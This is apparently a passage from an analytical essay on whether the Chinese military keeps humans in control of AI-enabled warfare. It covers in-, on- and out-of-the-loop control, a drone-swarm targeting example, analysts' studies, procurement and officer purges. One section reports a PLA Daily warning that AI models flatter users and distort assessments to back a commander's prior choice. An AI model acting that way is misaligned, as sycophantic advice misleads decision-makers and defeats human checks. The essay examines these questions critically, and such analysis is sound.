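
The figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because Li Shihua and colleagues cite no source for them and seem to compare different things. Three days is a plausible time for planning a day of air strikes across a whole theatre in 1991, while the figure for 2020 describes drones that carry both a camera and a weapon. Azerbaijan's strike drones also had human operators. Much of the time saved had been spent passing information between units, and the armies saved it without removing the person who decided. One operator with one drone can be fast enough, but the objection is much stronger when one commander has hundreds of weapons that all need a decision at once.

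Speed also makes human control harder at the strategic level, where everyone agrees that people should decide. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei, in PLA Daily in May 2020, imagined a fully automated battlefield on which AI quickly picks out targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, and designs the strikes. Each side would have less time to respond and a stronger temptation to strike first. A leader with five minutes to choose between launching missiles and risking their loss still has the authority to decide, but very little chance to use judgement.

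### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons usually distinguish three degrees of human control. A person in the loop approves each action, and a person on the loop supervises and can intervene. With people out of the loop, the machine acts without approval or supervision. Sheng and colleagues expect the PLA to move from in the loop to on the loop, and possibly to out of the loop. Lim finds the same progression in PLA Daily's coverage, with commanders delegating limited autonomy while keeping the authority to intervene. By these definitions, a commander who can still intervene is on the loop, so PLA Daily's assurance that commanders keep this authority does not fit the out-of-the-loop stage.

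A hypothetical example shows what people still decide under each arrangement. A swarm of drones reports 200 possible targets in 60 seconds, and the commander needs 10 seconds to review each one and approve or reject it.

A commander in the loop needs a little over 33 minutes to clear all 200 targets, and clears six in the first minute. Clearing them all within a minute would take 34 officers working without a pause. Whether the delay matters depends on the targets. Bridges will still be there after half an hour, but if the targets are missile launchers that drive away after five minutes, the commander will have reached only 30 of them. Approving targets in batches would save time, but then nobody would be checking each one.

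When the commander is on the loop, the drones attack after 60 seconds unless the commander objects. The commander can still examine only six of the 200 targets, or 3 per cent. Suppose that 10 of the 200 are ambulances. If the commander picks six targets at random, there is a 73 per cent chance that none is an ambulance. The commander can also call off the whole attack, but may see no reason to do so in that minute.

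Sheng and colleagues propose building points for human review into the decision process, with the system handing a case over to people whenever its confidence is low. This would help if the drones identify the ambulances with low confidence, because the commander will see those cases first. But the commander may never see ambulances that the drones misidentify with high confidence.

When humans are out of the loop, nobody reviews any of the 200. Human control consists of the limits the commander set before launch, such as the area, duration, kinds of target and number of weapons. These limits can provide a lot of control or very little. A swarm ordered to attack warships in an empty stretch of sea has few ways to go badly wrong, but one ordered to attack military vehicles in a crowded town has many, and the commander cannot correct its mistakes.

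Sheng and colleagues describe people in such a system as rule designers and final arbiters. People can design the rules in all three arrangements, but they can't be final arbiters in the last one, because an arbiter has to review the decision before the strike. Sheng and colleagues insist that an autonomous system is not simply "unmanned", and that it needs more human rules and supervision as its algorithms do more. But they don't explain how people could supervise decisions that machines make faster than anyone can follow.

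### What the commander gets to see

Even a commander with plenty of time may have less control than it seems, because AI also prepares the information behind the decision. In Zhang and Meng's PLA Daily article, algorithms sift battlefield data and rate how reliable and current each report is, and commanders receive a finished intelligence product instead of the raw data. If the swarm in the example had detected 1,000 objects and discarded 800 before reporting, its commander would be choosing only from the remaining 200.

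PLA Daily raised a related problem on 9 June 2026, warning that AI models tend to tell users what they want to hear, even when the users are plainly wrong (Liu Zhen, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). The newspaper attributed this tendency to how developers train models and to user feedback. It warned that in command, intelligence and wargaming, such a model could distort its assessments and ignore alternatives to support a choice the commander had already made.

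This undermines the reason that PLA Daily gave in 2024 for leaving final decisions to people. A human decision guards against the machine's errors only when the commander is inclined to doubt its advice. If a commander already favours an attack and the system supplies reasons for it, a person has approved the order, but neither the commander nor the system has checked the other. Staff officers who argue against the system's advice and can look at the raw data would be a better protection, but they would slow decisions down, and the PLA is adopting these systems largely to save time.

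## How foreign analysts read the claim

Foreign analysts explain the PLA's insistence on human commanders in four main ways. They see it as ideology inherited from Marx and Mao, as experts' caution about unreliable machines, as officers' defence of their own profession, or as a public assurance that conflicts with what the PLA is buying. More than one explanation can be true, but they lead to different expectations. For example, the insistence should fade as AI improves if it comes from caution, but not if it comes from ideology.

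### Inherited ideology

Pollpeter and Kerrigan collected 52 articles on intelligentized warfare published between 18 October 2017, when Xi called for intelligentization, and 1 December 2020. PLA Daily published 69 per cent of them, and the rest came from five other official outlets. The two analysts coded each article by theme and found human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems share the work, in 34 of the 52.

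They conclude that Chinese writers in general seem to be influenced by Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the most decisive factor in war. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on teaming. They do not say how many articles express this idea. They write that some authors refer to the teaching directly, and their footnote lists five articles, about a tenth of the sample, though these may only be examples.

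Citing Mao also doesn't show that the belief comes from him, since an officer writing in PLA Daily has reason to cite him whatever the argument. The American military, which has no Maoist tradition, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its use of AI, but that rule concerns who has authority over force and doesn't imply that people decide who wins. Ideology therefore explains the PLA's claim about victory better than it explains the PLA's rules about who gives the orders.

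Pollpeter and Kerrigan contrast the majority with a minority who expect machines to replace people completely. Their notes cite five articles for the minority view, and they cite four of those five for the human side as well:

| Author | What machines will do | What people have that machines lack |
|---|---|---|
| He Lei | Replace people wherever they can | The ability to design, produce and manage the machines |
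| Dong Jianmin | Cope with a battlefield too fast for the human brain | Better strategy, tactics and prediction of the enemy |
| Chai Shan | Run the command cycle in people's place | Creativity, and the status of "decisive factor" |
| Li Minghai | Make strategic decisions, with people out of the loop | Ingenuity |

He Lei's two statements are consistent, because people can create machines that replace them in battle. Dong's statements are also consistent, because a commander can have better judgement than a machine but be too slow to use that judgement.

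Chai is harder to interpret because Chai also writes, in the same article, that more complete data, stronger computing power and more advanced algorithms make victory more likely. If Chai considers people decisive, it is probably because they build those things. Li's statements conflict unless they concern different tasks or periods, and the CNA study's paraphrases are too short to tell whether they do. Only Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen appear to side entirely with machines. The disagreement that Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe therefore runs through individual articles more than it divides writers into two camps, partly because "decisive" has several meanings.

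The two analysts also warn that AI could weaken the PLA's long-claimed advantage over its opponents in the political indoctrination and will of its soldiers. If machines do the fighting, soldiers' willingness to die matters less, and the PLA needs engineers and inventive commanders more. The analysts inferred this themselves rather than finding it in the 52 articles. If they are right, the PLA has an ideological motive to keep saying that people are decisive just as its equipment makes the older version of the claim less plausible.

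### Professional caution

Chinese specialists also have practical reasons to keep people in charge. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discuss obstacles to developing or using it. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of these, defence industry researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 came from authors with other affiliations or none listed.

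Many of these experts feared that unreliable military AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians, fire on its own side, or fight badly. They also doubted the PLA's data, sensors and testing. Articles like these are better evidence of sincere belief than a newspaper slogan, because the experts were writing for other specialists and had little to gain by admitting weakness.

Bresnick does not claim that the authors influence the PLA, and notes that some had no access to its newest systems. Because criticism can damage a career in China, Bresnick treated recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. That is reasonable, but it may make the authors look more worried than they were, since people also recommend improvements to things that already work. The articles predate nearly all of the boom in large language models that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

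In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed military AI, and 40 said it could help with decisions, more than for any other use Takagi counted. The writers' worries about runaway weapons, biased data and accidental escalation closely resembled those in American articles. This supports the view that their caution is professional rather than ideological, because American authors reached similar worries without Marxist training.

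According to Takagi, some of the articles argued that AI would approach human intelligence but not surpass it until the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines outgrow human intelligence. Takagi then restates this as the claim that humans will always remain the decisive factor. That is a prediction better AI could refute, whereas the original claim is close to a truism, since it amounts to saying that machines will not surpass people until they do.

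Other articles in the same year predicted that AI would first improve commanders' decisions, then draw up whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions on the battlefield. One argument was that AI had already outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam and might likewise surpass most commanders. Exams are weak evidence of skill in command, but the argument shows that PLA Daily's editors were willing to print challenges to the claim that humans remain decisive.

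Takagi concludes that the PLA knows AI's limits but is betting on it anyway, because it expects AI to create new forms of war in which today's problems may no longer matter. (Takagi wrongly states that the party's 2017 congress did not mention intelligentization, but the error does not affect the analysis of the 2023 articles.) Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organization RAND. They reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, along with senior officers' public statements, and found that the PLA intends to integrate AI throughout the process of finding and striking targets. They also found that many of its decision-makers are beginning to recognize that this could create new vulnerabilities.

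### A defence of the officer corps

Officers may also defend human command because commanding is their job. Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, raises this possibility in the August 2026 study of PLA Daily. The newspaper's articles defend human command in the language of commanders and battlefields more than 20 times as often as in the language of party control. Lim cautions that the ratio measures vocabulary, not purpose, and that professional language can still protect officers' standing against both algorithms and politicians.

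The ratio does not rule out ideology either. An argument that draws on Engels, as Ma Rongsheng's does, can be thoroughly Marxist without mentioning the party's control of the army.

Lim also writes that PLA Daily insists on human command with increasing frequency. Most of the increase comes from the growth of AI coverage:

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
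| Give a human commander final authority or responsibility | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

If the share had stayed at its 2018 level, PLA Daily would have published about 117 such articles in 2025. Growth in volume therefore accounts for about 72 of the 108 additional articles, or two-thirds. A fairer comparison would use only articles about both AI and command, since an article on drone maintenance is unlikely to mention the commander's authority. Lim reports that this group roughly tripled. If it exactly tripled, its growth accounts for 90 of the 108, or five-sixths.

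The remaining increase is so small that it could depend on which years are compared. With 14 more such articles in 2018, the two shares would have been equal. The figures do support Lim's other point, that enthusiasm for AI has not replaced the assurance about commanders.

The counts come from full-text searches for keywords and nearby phrases, not from sorting the articles by hand. An article qualifies if it contains wording such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". The search could therefore count an article that describes the human in the loop as a stage the PLA will outgrow, and miss one that defends commanders in unusual words. For this reason, Lim presents the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper frames the issue in certain ways. The searches also cover authority and responsibility rather than Mao's claim about who wins, so the numbers cannot show how often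 PLA Daily repeats that claim.

The evidence that officers are defending their profession is circumstantial. Some of the best-known statements of the claim appeared in People's Daily and on the website of Qiushi, party outlets with no particular reason to protect officers' jobs. PLA Daily was also making the argument in 2018, well before Xi emptied the Central Military Commission, so the recent purges cannot explain where it came from. Professional interest may still help explain why officers like the argument.

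### What the PLA is buying

After studying what the PLA publishes, CSET's researchers examined what it tries to buy. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) gathered more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 for *China’s Military AI Wish List*. They found the PLA's requests using keywords and a language model, then read many of them by hand. One request was for a system to help commanders plan responses to major events. Another was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for systems to forecast unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data.

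Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues do not know which systems worked or whether the PLA adopted them, and their data exclude classified documents. Nouwens (2025) judges in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders lack the reliable information needed to measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

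These requests are consistent with the assurance that commanders will have the final say. Decision-support systems advise a person who decides, and none of the command systems that Probasco and colleagues describe would override the commander. But the researchers left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies, and those requests are the most likely to include machines that attack without approval.

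The apparent conflict concerns what the systems are for. In their summary, Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA views decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Later they write only that it "may be particularly interested" in them for that reason. The more cautious wording fits their evidence better, because none of the decision-support requests they describe mentions weak officers. They cite another source for that point.

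The same three researchers, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), took the idea further in *China's AI Arsenal*, published in Foreign Affairs in March. They argue that China's leaders distrust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. They write that the PLA "may be tempted" to use AI as an alternative to its weak and inexperienced officers. They add that relying heavily on AI could lead the PLA to misread an opponent's signals, especially since an enemy could feed the systems false information through social media.

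The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) had presented a similar idea a year earlier. It describes China as using data and predictive software to offset its lack of recent combat experience. But Pollpeter and Kerrigan had looked for a related argument and found that none of the 52 articles they studied proposed AI as a remedy for the "five incapables", the PLA's own slogan for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Their sample ends in 2020, so the PLA's thinking may have changed since.

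### Lim's reply and the purges

Lim replies to CSET's researchers that PLA Daily contains almost no support for using AI to replace weak commanders' judgement. Lim argues that if the leadership is doing this, it is imposing the practice on the PLA against the PLA's stated position, which is a reason to doubt that it will succeed.

The reply conflates two kinds of substitution. A machine could take over a commander's authority, which PLA Daily rejects, or it could supply skill that the commander lacks, while the commander still signs the order and answers for it. CSET's researchers mean something close to the second, which PLA Daily's assurance does not rule out. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng came close to proposing it in PLA Daily with their shared AI system for commanders. Weak officers would gain the most from such a system, though the two writers did not call the PLA's officers weak.

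The purges make the question of skill urgent. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Their fall left only two of the commission's seven members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. The News International's *China removes top generals from Military Commission* (2026) reports that the state removed Zhang Youxia and Liu from its parallel commission in August. The Politburo expelled them from the party and the military in September, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

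Lim thinks Xi is purging commanders because he distrusts them, and turning to AI in the hope that machines will make up for the loss. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence of a plan, because Xi called for military intelligentization in 2017 and other armed forces are buying similar systems without purging their generals. Xi has also begun to fill some of the vacant posts, though new appointments do not restore the experience of the men who left. According to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026), insignia and seating at a November meeting in Beijing revealed new commanders for the PLA's regional theatre commands.

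#### False reports as training data

Lim's second objection is that the data may be unreliable. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report what the leadership wants to hear. If developers train a decision-support system on exaggerated readiness reports and invented exercise results, it will give bad advice with high confidence. Disciplinary rules that the Central Military Commission issued at the end of 2025 warn against fabricated training results, which shows that the leadership knows false reporting happens.

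The objection applies only to systems that learn from what officers report. Lim accepts that systems that analyze sonar or satellite images are much less exposed to it. The objection therefore doesn't cover much of what Probasco and colleagues found, since most of the targeting requests were for locating and tracking objects with sensors. Even the strategic decision support systems in the requests they describe would rely mainly on news, social media and commercial data. The PLA may well have systems that use its internal reports, but it would have good reason to classify them.

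PLA Daily discusses AI data quality and false reporting separately. Lim found about 340 articles on the quality of the data behind AI, and between 50 and 70 a year that mention false or concealed reporting. The phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But in some 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control, Lim found none that connected pressure on officers to misreport with the data that military AI would learn from.

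Lim suggests that PLA writers are silent either because they have not noticed the connection or because they know they cannot publish it, since doing so would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. Open sources cannot show which is true. Lim argues that the silence is damaging in either case, because an army cannot address a problem that it cannot discuss in its own newspaper. That goes too far, since the PLA can also discuss problems in classified reports and closed meetings, but officers outside those meetings would get no warning from the newspaper.

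Despite this silence, PLA Daily publishes complaints about weak officers, faulty data and unreliable algorithms. The June 2026 warning about flattering AI models, which Liu reported, attributed the flattery to the way developers train them, and a writer can safely blame developers. Officers who flatter their superiors out of fear could also corrupt the advice those superiors receive, but a writer who said so would have to explain what the officers feared.
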